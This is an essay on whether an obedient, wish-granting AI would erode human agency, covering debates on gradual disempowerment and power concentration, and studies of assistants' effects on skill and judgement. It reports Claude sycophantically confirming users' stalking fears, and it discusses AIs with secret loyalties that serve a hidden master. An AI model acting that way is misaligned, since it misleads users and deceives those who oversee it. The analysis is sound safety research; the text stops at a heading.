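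Players' own accounts are closer to the case, though they are only anecdotes. One reader of the essay plays Skyrim, a fantasy game whose difficulty players can lower at any time. He finds the game more satisfying on a hard setting, but is tempted to lower the difficulty after every hard battle. Another reader thinks the ventilation shafts in Deus Ex: Human Revolution, which lead around almost every obstacle, undermine an otherwise well-designed game.

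A genie would be more tempting than Hillary's helicopter, which someone has to book and can't fly in a storm. If the climber considers wishing herself home every ten minutes during a ten-hour climb, she has to refuse 60 times. With a 2 per cent chance of giving in each time, she would finish only about 30 per cent of her climbs (0.98 to the power of 60). She could tell the AI to ignore her until evening, but she might try to cancel the instruction, as Alice did when she wanted fast food. She can still keep the obstacle, but she needs more self-control or a mountain where her AI can't hear her.

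Danger is harder to preserve. Some climbers think a climb counts only if they could die on it, and Bostrom briefly suggests zones where no AI would rescue anyone. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen if a climber is dying in a crevasse in such a zone and shouts that she regrets her choice. If the AI saves her, she was never in the danger she wanted, but if it doesn't, she dies for the sake of a game when anyone could have saved her just by asking. A society could decide to allow that, much as ours allows people to climb without ropes.

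Sport might also become too predictable. Astral Codex Ten imagines a computer that can predict exactly how much each weightlifter will be able to lift after a given period of training, and doubts that weightlifting would still be a sport. The lifters could agree not to ask the computer, but one spectator who asked and told the others could spoil the contest for everyone.

### Raising the child

If an AI could do every part of a father's job better than he could, it would never lose its temper, and it would notice a fever before he did. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom says that replacing the father with a superior robot would still destroy something valuable, because it would end a relationship between two particular people. He thinks this might be true even if the robot looked exactly like the father and nobody noticed the exchange.

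This is a stronger case than the mountain, because the father hasn't invented an obstacle. If his daughter wants him to read to her, the AI can't grant her wish by reading to her itself, however well it reads. Bostrom makes a similar point that people might insist on human priests, prostitutes and politicians even if machines could do everything they do.

But Bostrom's argument applies only to relationships that already exist. A newborn has no relationship with anyone outside the womb, and if an AI fed and comforted her from the first night, she might come to want the AI. Parents could avoid this by feeding her themselves, and many no doubt would. They would be choosing less skilful care, to the child's slight disadvantage, for the sake of a bond they expected to be good for both her and them. Whether they were right would depend partly on how much a child's love grows out of relying on someone,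 which is a question for psychology.

Even a father who stayed close to his child would lose part of his old role. Today, a father who sits up all night with a sick child may be the reason she is safe. With a wish-granting AI, she would be safe anyway, and he would sit there because she wanted him. He would be more like a grandparent who visits often, whom the child loves but doesn't depend on for food or medicine. Many grandparents are very happy with this arrangement, but most of them once raised children who did depend on them.

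### Being needed, rescue and discovery

Yudkowsky thinks people need to be needed. He compares the novels of Iain M. Banks, in which vastly intelligent machines called Minds run a rich and peaceful society, with C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children help to fight a witch whom the lion Aslan could have defeated without them. He complains that in both, a more powerful being has taken over as main character. Giving people small tasks that a Mind could do better in an instant would not restore that role to them.

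A wish-granting AI differs from Aslan because it has no plans of its own, so it can't be the hero of the story. But Yudkowsky also complains that Banks's characters get what they want by asking a Mind instead of relying on their own strength, and that complaint applies to any genie. In *Free to Optimize*, he mentions a claim that animals would rather reward themselves than be rewarded by a caretaker, but says he doesn't know whether the result is genuine. A reader of his complaint about Banks answered that people who need to be needed could live somewhere without Minds and let everyone else enjoy the society in the novels. That would work for hobbies, but a baker who moved there would still know that her customers were going without something better in order to need her.

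Bostrom suggests that people could create needs for each other. Person A might pledge to be sad unless person B climbs Everest, so that the climb really would make A happier. Astral Codex Ten calls this a little gimmicky, and it is, because A could wish the sadness away at any time and took it on only to give B something to do.

A choir needs its tenors because its members want to sing together, and a recording of perfect tenors would not give them that. No one invented this need as a favour to the tenors. People could therefore go on needing each other wherever the thing they want includes a particular person taking part, as in choirs, football teams, marriages and friendships. They would stop needing each other for bread, medicine and repairs, which they want no matter who provides them. Suits's Skepticus might call the choir another game because its members could survive without it, but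 people could also survive without most of the things they love.

Rescue would disappear almost completely. If the AI puts out every fire, people will no longer need brave firefighters to save them. That is a loss for people who find meaning in such work, though it would be perverse to keep fires burning for their benefit. Yudkowsky observes that relieving suffering can't give life a lasting meaning anyway, since a rescuer who succeeds completely has nothing left to do.

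Discovery would survive only in part. A student could still work out a proof for herself and enjoy the moment when it became clear, but she would not be the first to know it, or be able to tell her neighbours anything the AI couldn't. Bostrom suggests that ignorance might become so scarce that people would save up unsolved mysteries. Chace doubts that the world would ever run out of problems, because every problem people have solved so far has revealed several new ones. Chace may well be right, but an AI that could do anything possible would be better at the new problems too, so people would not be needed to solve them.

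Politics may be where people would still need one another most. Astral Codex Ten notes that even in a utopia people would have to decide questions such as whether to allow climbing zones without rescue. If half a valley's residents want to keep it wild and the other half want to build there, no AI can grant both wishes, and somebody has to persuade, compromise or give way. The residents could ask their AIs to negotiate for them and would probably get a better bargain, but they would be handing over one of the few jobs that still required them to deal with each other.

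## Whether people could use the AI to keep their influence

The haulier who handed over her contracts, prices and lorries could ask her AI whether she was losing control of her business and, if so, how to get it back. A wish-granting AI would tell her the truth and do what it could to help. Voters, workers and ministers could ask the same question about their country. This is a serious problem for the theory of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over many years while owning AIs that could have warned them.

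### The objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised the objection in a comment on Kulveit's announcement of the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He supposes that developers have learned, at little extra cost, to make an AI that reliably serves one person. People would then ask their AIs where a proposed way of running a company or a government would lead. If the answer was that everybody would end up powerless, they would choose something else. He finds it hard to believe that board members and ministers would never ask, since they care a lot about keeping their power.

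Greenblatt expects each person to have an AI representative that looks after their interests. His argument does not depend on people being public-spirited, or even on their reaching agreements. It draws on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which says that an AI acting for a person could do whatever an equally able AI with its own aims could do to gain influence. People should therefore keep roughly the share of resources they started with, as long as they save as much as others do.

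A critic in the same discussion imagined two teams of people and AIs, of which only the more powerful will survive the week. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives its AI the same instruction but insists that its people stay in charge. The critic expects Team A to survive, with its people no longer in power. Greenblatt answers that Team B's condition barely weakens the team, because its AI can act just as ruthlessly and only has to leave its people the final say over how to use what the team gains. He thinks it doesn't matter if AIs make all the decisions, as long as people get to spend the profits.

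By that standard, the haulier has lost very little, but her drivers, who own no part of the firm, get nothing from this reply.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson asks how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of AI companies could lose their power if AI were aligned. He thinks they would want truthful AI, have it, and hear about the danger in time, and that only a few dozen people would have to agree on what to do. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

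Duvenaud agreed that Greenblatt's objection was obvious and that the paper did not directly address it. He replied that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve collective action problems, such as the one that led both haulage firms to hand over their decisions. He was not certain of this, and thought it depended on whether such problems get "easier to solve as everyone gets smarter together, or harder".

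### A hundred firms

An invented example shows how truthful advice could fail to help. Each of 100 firms can hand its decisions to AI. A firm that does so gains 10 a year, but every firm, itself included, loses 0.2 a year, perhaps because the dismissed staff used to buy the firms' goods. Handing over its decisions therefore leaves a firm 9.8 better off, whatever the other 99 do. But if all 100 do it, each gains 10 and loses 100 × 0.2 = 20, which leaves it 10 a year worse off than if none had.

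Suppose one owner asks her AI what is going to happen. It truthfully tells her that all the firms are heading for −10 and that she can't prevent this by herself. If she alone holds back, she will end at −19.8, because the other 99 decisions will still harm her firm and she will miss the gain from handing over. The other owners get the same answer, and they all hand over.

Firms that hand over stay above zero until the fiftieth joins them. When ten have handed over, for example, each of those ten is at 8 and each of the other 90 is at −2. But the 100 firms together lose from the start, because each handover gains one firm 10 and costs the whole group 20. An honest AI would at least let the owners see this early, while most of them still had something to gain from an agreement.

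Greenblatt's reply says that the owners keep control of the profits. If so, the cost of 0.2 has to represent harm that the firms do to one another, such as lost customers or pollution, rather than the owners' loss of control. He accepts that such harms could be enormous, and mentions industry on a scale that boils the oceans. But he thinks protecting people from them would not be very expensive, and he expects rival groups to agree on limits before industry reached that scale.

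### Whether AI would make agreements easier

The owners' AIs could draft a contract that binds nobody unless all 100 firms sign it, so no owner could profit by refusing while the others hold back. Even a selfish owner would sign, because signing keeps her at 0, while refusing leads all the firms to hand over control and leaves her at −10. Negotiations among 100 firms would take people months, but AI representatives might finish them overnight.

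A smaller agreement could also be worthwhile. If 80 firms hold back and 20 hand over, the 80 end at −4, which is better than −10, but the 20 outsiders end at 6. Every member would rather be an outsider, and in a real market the outsiders could use their extra money to drive the members out of business.

AI could also help with enforcement. A member who secretly hands over gains 9.8. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the fine must be above 98 to make cheating unprofitable on average, and a firm might not be able to pay that much. If AI inspectors catch nine in ten, a fine of 11 is enough.

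Davidson adds that the leaders of states and AI companies probably face this kind of choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose, in the example, that if one firm breaks the agreement, all the others hand over the following year. The firm that broke it gains 9.8 once and then loses 10 every year after. Breaking the agreement would appeal only to an owner who cared about each year less than half as much as the year before.

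But people may face this choice only once. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) describes a dilemma in which everyone has an automated organisation and the right to overrule it. Each person would like to wait until the others have used that right, outcompete them, and only then take back control of their own organisation. If a year's lead is enough to bankrupt every rival, nobody will be left to punish the person who waited. Whether people can reach an agreement therefore depends heavily on how quickly a lead becomes permanent.

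No court can reliably enforce a contract between powerful states, as one can between hauliers. Davidson, who made the objection, also tried to build the best case against it. He starts from the problem that one country's AI can't be sure another country's AI will keep a promise unless it inspects the other's code and training data. The other country refuses because it fears the inspector will steal its secrets. A wish-granting AI would be a superb inspector, but the other side's AI would be equally good at hiding things. The countries could instead hand their armed forces to an AI that enforced the deal, but Davidson expects them to be wary of that. He adds that some enemies despise each other so much that they refuse deals that would benefit both.

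Duvenaud imagines several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The more sophisticated diplomats might each try to commit first. For example, one might bind its state never to accept less than two-thirds of some disputed land, so that its neighbour has to give way. If the neighbour's diplomat makes the same commitment at the same time, the two states can't make a deal. Less sophisticated diplomats might refuse a complicated bargain because their state might later lose its power as a result. Very able negotiators could therefore make some agreements harder to reach, although they would also find bargains that human diplomats miss.

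Another critic of Greenblatt argued, much as Mowshowitz does, that a company whose AIs can simulate a meeting in seconds could not wait for people to think. Greenblatt replied that the AIs could run the company while its owners asked now and then where it was heading. This seems right for hauliers, who could survive a bad month while they thought it over, but it is less reassuring for two armies that could each destroy the other in an afternoon.

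Some people would not want the agreement or the advice. Steven Byrnes, another participant in the forum discussion, was torn about Greenblatt's objection. His pessimistic argument was a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. Hugo Chávez introduced price controls as president of Venezuela, although he could have consulted the world's best economists, who in Byrnes's view would all have told him that the controls would harm the country. Religious people would avoid an AI known for talking believers out of their faith. If a minister asked a wish-granting AI for good arguments that all was well, it would presumably provide them.

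In the comments on Kulveit's announcement, one reader replied that people who ignore advice suffer a one-time loss of influence, which need not lead to everyone losing it. If only 1 per cent listened, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold, but those who listened would keep their share and could help others to listen. This is a good argument that disempowerment need not be total, but the other 99 per cent would still lose nearly everything the theory says they would.

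### Power concentration

An obedient AI gives its controllers what they ask for, including more power over other people. Many critics of gradual disempowerment therefore think power is more likely to pass to a few people than for everyone to lose it. *Extreme power concentration*, a research overview on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI that reliably did what its operators wanted could produce states more stable and more totalitarian than any before. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, has a profile of the problem, also called *Extreme power concentration*, which rates two of the causes as fairly likely. AI could replace human workers, and developers who use AI to improve their AI could gain a big lead over everyone else. 80,000 Hours expects that most people would then have no meaningful say in the decisions that shape their lives.

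This could happen without anyone planning it. GideonF describes companies that run themselves, where only the board members who could switch off the AI chief executive still have any influence. Davidson finds the story of gradual loss much more convincing when it ends this way, with owners letting competition continue and everyone else losing out.

Power could also pass to a few people by force. GideonF writes that a dictatorship could last indefinitely once AI has replaced the soldiers who might mutiny and the workers who might strike. He draws on work by Drago and Laine and by Davidson and colleagues, and mentions AIs that are loyal to a single leader or that have a secret loyalty. An AI with a secret loyalty might grant all its users' wishes until the person it really served wanted something else. The model assumes that the AI is obedient, which this one would not be, but its users might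 have no way of knowing that. Even an AI built to obey the law could protect a dictator if he had written the law to keep himself in office.

David Manheim, commenting on GideonF's post, doubted how much of this was new. He said that a majority of citizens in a democracy can't reliably get one company's data centre switched off today, and he thought power concentration had so far had little to do with AI. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, disagreed about the last few years but also saw the process as continuing an older trend. He said that Duvenaud would stress how much changes once people become redundant. Manheim's example seems fair as a description of the present, but citizens can still strike, and the company still needs some of them to work.

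Kulveit doubts that the people at the top would really be in charge. In a reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that British officials still collect taxes in the name of the King. Medieval kings had a lot of say in setting those taxes and could spend the money, but the present King has almost no say in either. Kulveit expects AIs to serve the institution itself, with a president or chief executive who signs what they produce.

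Another reader objected that the history of the English monarchy looks more like a series of violent takeovers than a gradual loss of power. Parliament fought Charles I and had him beheaded, and James II lost his throne when he defied it. Later kings gave up their remaining power largely because they knew what had happened to Charles and James.

Kulveit's argument depends on whom a government's AI obeys. If it obeys the president personally, he says, the republic becomes a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would fight that. If it obeys the state in general, no particular person can direct it. A wish-granting AI fits the first case better, since it acts on somebody's wishes. But a country could set up its AI to act only on orders that the president, parliament and courts had all approved. People would still control it jointly, but a deadlock among the three institutions might leave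 it carrying out old orders for years.

Even a single ruler's power might eventually pass to an AI. GideonF suggests that a dictator might prefer a trusted AI successor to a human one. If he ordered a wish-granting AI to run the country by his principles after his death and to ignore anyone who disagreed, it would keep obeying him, and no living person could withdraw the order. Humans would then be completely disempowered by an AI with no aims of its own.

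### Whether owning capital would protect people

Like Barnett, Davidson expects income from property to replace wages. If AI does all the work, he argues, all income goes to whoever owns the companies, land and machines, and he expects the owners to be human. They wouldn't need to understand investing, because their AIs would invest for them.

One of the paper's authors said in the forum discussion that he had very little sense of what his own shares were doing, and suspected that many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in their companies. The reader he was answering replied that companies still serve their shareholders fairly well, which is why people are happy to buy shares. He asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, or why no politician would win votes by campaigning against starvation. These are good questions, but they assume that ordinary people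 still have shares or an effective vote.

Owning some capital could also keep a person comfortable without preserving her influence. Suppose AI earns everyone 10 per cent a year. A retired nurse with 200,000 receives 20,000 a year and spends it all. A company founder with 20 million receives 2 million in the first year, and each year he spends a tenth of his return and reinvests the rest. After 30 years, she still has 200,000 and he has about 265 million. His fortune has grown from 100 times hers to more than 1,300 times hers, although her AI invested just as well as his. If prices have not risen, she lives as she did before. But he can outbid her for land and afford far more political campaigning.

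The first of two practical difficulties Kulveit raises is that a fund can't easily track an economy in upheaval. A reader replying on his behalf noted that most people in the United States and Canada at the time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. Someone else answered that the legal restrictions would also keep AIs out, so they gave AIs no advantage over people. Davidson concluded that the restrictions would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest.

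The other difficulty is that people who live on capital depend on property law. Davidson objected that property already depends on the state, so he couldn't see what would change. The reader answered that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. In a world without wages, everyone who lives on capital would be like the pensioner, and one bad law could ruin them for good, which is a convincing reason not to rely on capital alone.

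Duvenaud compares people to monkeys who own a valuable forest beside a city. Some humans in the city speak up for the monkeys, but others care only about growth. The city keeps taxing the forest and bidding for it until even the monkeys with investments have to sell, and they later go broke paying rent. He invites readers to say where the comparison fails. The bidding is one such place, because wish-granting AIs would not want the forest for themselves.

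Greenblatt thinks the owners of AI could easily afford to keep everyone else alive. He estimates that feeding all humans would cost around 1 per cent of the world's present output, and expects that share to fall as AI makes the economy grow. A critic replied that letting people live as comfortably as they do now would cost closer to 100 per cent of present output. If output grew a hundredfold, that would still be only 1 per cent of the new total. But the people who depended on the owners would have no way to make them provide this support.

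### One controller, a few, or everyone

People might lose agency, meaning and social role, but these do not all depend in the same way on who controls the AI. If one person controls it, everyone else's agency lasts only as long as he permits it. If he granted all their private wishes and forbade only political ones, they could plan their own holidays and gardens but would have no say in their society.

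A selfish controller who kept the AI to himself might do less damage to social roles than a generous one. If a generous controller gave people everything they asked for, a baker's customers would no longer need her bread. People without AI would still have to bake, nurse and mend bicycles for one another, provided the selfish controller left them enough land and materials. Their work would be as useful as it is today, so they could find the same meaning in it. But they would be poorer and less safe than under a generous controller, and would have just as little power over the man in charge.

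If a few companies or states control the AI, people have slightly more agency, since someone who dislikes one company's terms might be able to move to another. The rivals may also restrain each other. Davidson is probably right that a small group can reach agreements more easily than a large one, but its members could also agree to divide everyone else's land and markets among themselves. If they failed to agree, they might go to war. None of the rivals would need ordinary people's work, so social roles would survive mainly where the AI's services were too expensive or where people wanted a particular person's company. Most people would have to find meaning in what they did for its own sake.

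*The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) proposes spreading control more widely by requiring developers to let outside firms adapt AI models to different users' interests, without making the models fully public. If everyone had their own wish-granting AI, people would have more agency in their private lives than under either of the other arrangements. They could still lose their collective influence as the 100 firms did, and unequal wealth would still give some of them far more say than others.

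Social roles, and the meaning people get from being useful, would shrink most in this last case. The baker would be free of landlords, lenders and any single ruler, but her only customers would be people who came for her company.

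## What AI assistants do to judgement and skill

Nobody can yet study the effects of a wish-granting AI, but hundreds of millions of people use assistants that do roughly what they ask. Researchers have begun to measure how these assistants affect their users, and the results are relevant to the claim that constant help weakens the person who receives it.

Researchers have looked for losses of skill, judgement and agency. Take a woman whose AI writes all her letters. If she can no longer write a decent one herself, she has lost a skill. If she can't tell whether a letter it drafted to her sister is fair, her judgement has suffered. If it no longer occurs to her to write to her sister unless the AI suggests it, she has lost some agency. Most studies measure skill, a few measure judgement, and hardly any measure agency.

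### When losing a skill disempowers someone

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, gives the most careful definition of a loss of judgement. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values.

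Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the land is scrub when endangered species live there. It might press her into putting economic needs first, although she cares more about the forest. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but have the AI write her public comment because she is short of time, and send one that doesn't express her view.

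Deskilling is distinct from disempowerment. Sailors who rely on GPS and can no longer steer by the stars have lost a skill, but they still know where they are and can go where they like. On this definition they are not disempowered, unlike the minister who can no longer follow a budget. Taking advice is not disempowering in itself either, since children sensibly defer to their parents.

The definition covers what happens to a person in a situation, not what she is still able to do. The woman who sent the wrong comment, for example, could have written the right one. A study based on this definition can therefore show that an AI led people astray, but not that its help made them less capable.

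### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user meant harm. That left 110,233, or about 7 per cent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each for distorted beliefs, moral judgements handed to the AI, and personal decisions handed to the AI, using the ratings none, mild, moderate and severe. To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the conversations.

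A transcript rarely shows a person's deeper values or what she did next, so most of the ratings measure potential for harm. A doctor has this potential with every patient, because he controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, but he does harm only if he acts against what the patient considers her interests. To find actual harm, the researchers used the model to search the conversations for signs of it, such as users feeling regret or acting on a false belief.

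Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the model detected that someone had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent, that someone had acted against their own values. It detected no actual distortion of value judgements. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs, 48,000 with actual distorted beliefs and 18,000 with actual distorted actions.

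Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture, and less than 1 per cent of those about software development. Software development accounted for about 40 per cent of all use, so the low overall rate partly reflects how many people use Claude to write code.

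When beliefs were at risk, Claude usually agreed with something the user already thought and rarely invented claims outright. Some users suspected relatives or intelligence agencies of stalking them, and Claude told them that this was "CONFIRMED". They built on each confirmation, and most such conversations escalated. When actions were at risk, users often asked for complete scripts for personal messages and appeared to send them word for word. Some also asked how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users later told Claude that they regretted sending the messages, saying things like "it wasn't me".

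A wish-granting AI would avoid much of the first problem. A man who asks whether his neighbours are spying on him normally wants the truth, so an assistant that simply agrees with him has not granted his wish. But a woman who asks for a message to her former partner and sends it has had her wish granted, and she may still regret it. The 0.018 per cent is therefore a better guide to the dangers of obedience than the larger figures. An AI that understood the woman better, though, might have written a message she would not have regretted.

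### How far to trust the figures

To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Three scales measured the kinds of distortion, and the other four measured circumstances that might make distortion more likely, such as a user's distress or dependence on the AI. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. The 96 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

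Small errors can greatly distort a count of something rare. The 0.076 per cent amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly rated one in every 200 of the 110,233 remaining conversations as severe, it would produce about 550 false alarms, nearly half the total. A test on 50 conversations could not rule out an error rate that small.

In a separate check for errors in the other direction, the small model discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion. Someone who regrets sending a message may also never tell the AI. Sharma and colleagues think they probably undercounted actual harm, and they warn against treating any of the rates as precise.

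All four authors have ties that could have biased the study. The paper lists Sharma and McCain as working at Anthropic, which makes Claude and supplied the models that did the rating. Douglas and Duvenaud, who supervised the project, had both helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. A company has a reason to find little wrong with its product, and people who have predicted a loss of human influence may be quicker to see signs of one. I see no way to tell whether either interest affected the results, because the conversations are private. But the researchers published their prompts and rating scales, so other companies could repeat the study on their own assistants.

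### A rise over the year, and high approval

The same researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of actual harm also rose that summer, then fell towards the end of the period.

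Nobody knows why the rates rose. Anthropic released new models at about the same time, but the rates climbed over several months instead of jumping on the release date. People were talking to Claude more about risky subjects such as relationships, but the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Claude may also have been making fewer plain mistakes, so fewer people sent feedback about those and troubled conversations made up a larger share of the feedback.

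Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. They also approved more often than average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, but much less often when they had acted against their values. This partly supports Mitelut and colleagues' doubt that people would notice an AI taking over their decisions. People seem not to notice when they have adopted a false belief, though they do sometimes notice that they have sent a message they didn't mean.

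The ratings can't show that users preferred a distorting answer to a better one, because users had no better answer to compare it with. *Who's in Charge?* also tests a preference model, a program companies use in training to predict which answers people would like. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the answers this program scored highest didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common.

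### Learning with an assistant at hand

Experimenters can test what people can do without AI by giving it to some of them and then taking it away. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial, published in 2025, in which Bastani and colleagues did this with about 1,000 secondary-school pupils. Pupils who could use GPT-4 freely while practising maths did 48 per cent better in practice than pupils without it, but 17 per cent worse in an exam where nobody could use AI. They had gained less skill from their practice, rather than forgotten maths they already knew.

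*Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers millions of exercises on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and it also reports less study time and less learning. It covers far more people and a far longer period than the trial, but nobody assigned the students to use AI or go without it, so other changes in how they studied might explain part of the result.

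Adults who learn at work show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and a random half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap the paper gives as 17 per cent, and had not completed the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had met more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how.

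Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the work on a fellowship there, so the company had little to gain from this result. The study covered only one library over about an hour, and it didn't test whether the programmers with AI would have caught up after a week of using Trio. Those programmers seem to have had some idea that they were learning less, because they rated their own learning lower than the other group rated theirs.

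*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the help was always correct, so wrong answers, which chatbots sometimes give, could not explain any poor learning. The 124 participants worked on logic puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. During the middle part of the experiment, some of them could ask for a hint that revealed the correct position of one object. A simple program supplied the hints. Because it was always right, it is in this one respect more like a wish-granting AI than any chatbot is. Each hint reduced the participant's score by a fraction of a point, and the deduction was smaller for some people than for others.

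Every group got better at the puzzles between the first part and the last, in which nobody had hints. People who had never been offered hints improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, those with expensive hints by 1.66, and those with cheap hints by 1.32. These differences are consistent with the worry, but the evidence for them is weak. The difference between no hints and cheap hints is significant only by a lenient statistical test, and all the groups were equally accurate in the last part, though people who had had cheap hints were slower.

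*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) comes closer to measuring agency. Liu and colleagues ran three experiments, on fractions and on reading. In the reading experiment, participants answered five questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar and then three without it, while a control group answered all eight alone. Participants could skip any question. Across the experiments, people who had been given AI did worse and gave up more readily once it was removed. Persistence is part of agency, so giving up more readily is more worrying than a lower quiz score. But people may skip questions because they are irritated at losing a useful tool, and that irritation would soon wear off.

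### Help that left learning intact

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment used AI in different ways. Four had it write the code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two had the AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood the code, and scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the high scorers might have learned well anyway.

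The puzzle experiment had a similar result. Wu and colleagues found that the number of hints people requested made no clear difference to how much they improved, after accounting for their initial ability and how long they worked on each puzzle before asking. People who worked alone for longer improved more. Again, they chose how long to work alone rather than being assigned a time, and 33 of the 82 people who could ask for hints never did.

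*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial of an AI tutor designed to make students work through the reasoning themselves instead of giving them the answer. These students learned more, in less time, than students in a class that used active-learning methods. This is strong evidence against the idea that help from AI must weaken people. It is less reassuring about an AI that grants every wish, because the tutor did not always give students what they would have asked for. A wish-granting AI would teach as well only if the student asked to be taught and did not ask for the answer halfway through.

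*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, found that most of them thought learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and by trial and error. Some had set themselves rules to prevent this. One refused to use any function without understanding its purpose. In 12 of the 13 interviews, developers no longer needed to ask senior colleagues how to implement something, because the AI told them, but they still asked about business rules and the design of whole systems. The senior developers therefore lost a small part of their social role, though they may have welcomed having fewer questions to answer.

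People also report gains. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 36.9 per cent said they had done work that was previously beyond their reach. If that is accurate, AI widened the range of aims they could pursue, which is a gain in agency as long as they have the AI. But the survey relied on self-reports and had no comparison group. Wu and colleagues found that performance with hints led to overestimates of how well people would do without them, which is a reason to be careful about such impressions.

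### Doctors after routine AI help

Most of the learning experiments involved people acquiring a skill. Colonoscopy is a better test of whether people lose a skill they already have. A doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on her screen as she looks. Patients of doctors who find more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

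The evidence for a loss of skill comes from Poland. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after four centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures in the three months before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures in the three months after. That is a fall of about a fifth in a measure that matters to patients. But the study was not randomised, and differences in the patients or the season might explain some of the fall.

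A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did better only while they had AI, then returned to about their starting rate.

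The two results conflict less than they appear to. Both studies report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding a growth after AI with the odds before. A ratio below 1 means a loss. The Polish estimate is 0.69 (plausible range 0.53 to 0.89), and the estimate for the experienced Norwegian doctors is 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A true value of 0.8 would fit both ranges, and would lower a doctor's detection rate from 28 per cent to about 24 per cent. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different kinds of growth, but neither rules out a modest loss.

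The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may not have relied on it much, in which case there was little reason for their own skill to fade. The trial had no control group that went without AI throughout, and one of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 colonoscopies in the final phase.

Doctors also worry about "never-skilling", which *Process-Constituted Intelligence* describes as the danger that trainees who rely on AI from the start never acquire a skill. The Norwegian trial can't settle this, because even its least experienced doctors had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at six doctors in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and found that those who had trained with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies than those who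 had trained in the usual way. Six doctors are too few to prove much, but the result is the opposite of what someone worried about never-skilling would expect. Trainees may learn what polyps look like when an AI points them out, but they learn little from a program that an AI writes for them unless they study it.

A doctor who can no longer find adenomas alone may be disempowered, depending on whether the machine works. While it works, she is like the sailor with GPS. If it fails and she doesn't realise she is missing adenomas, her beliefs about her patient are wrong.

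### Companions and heavy users

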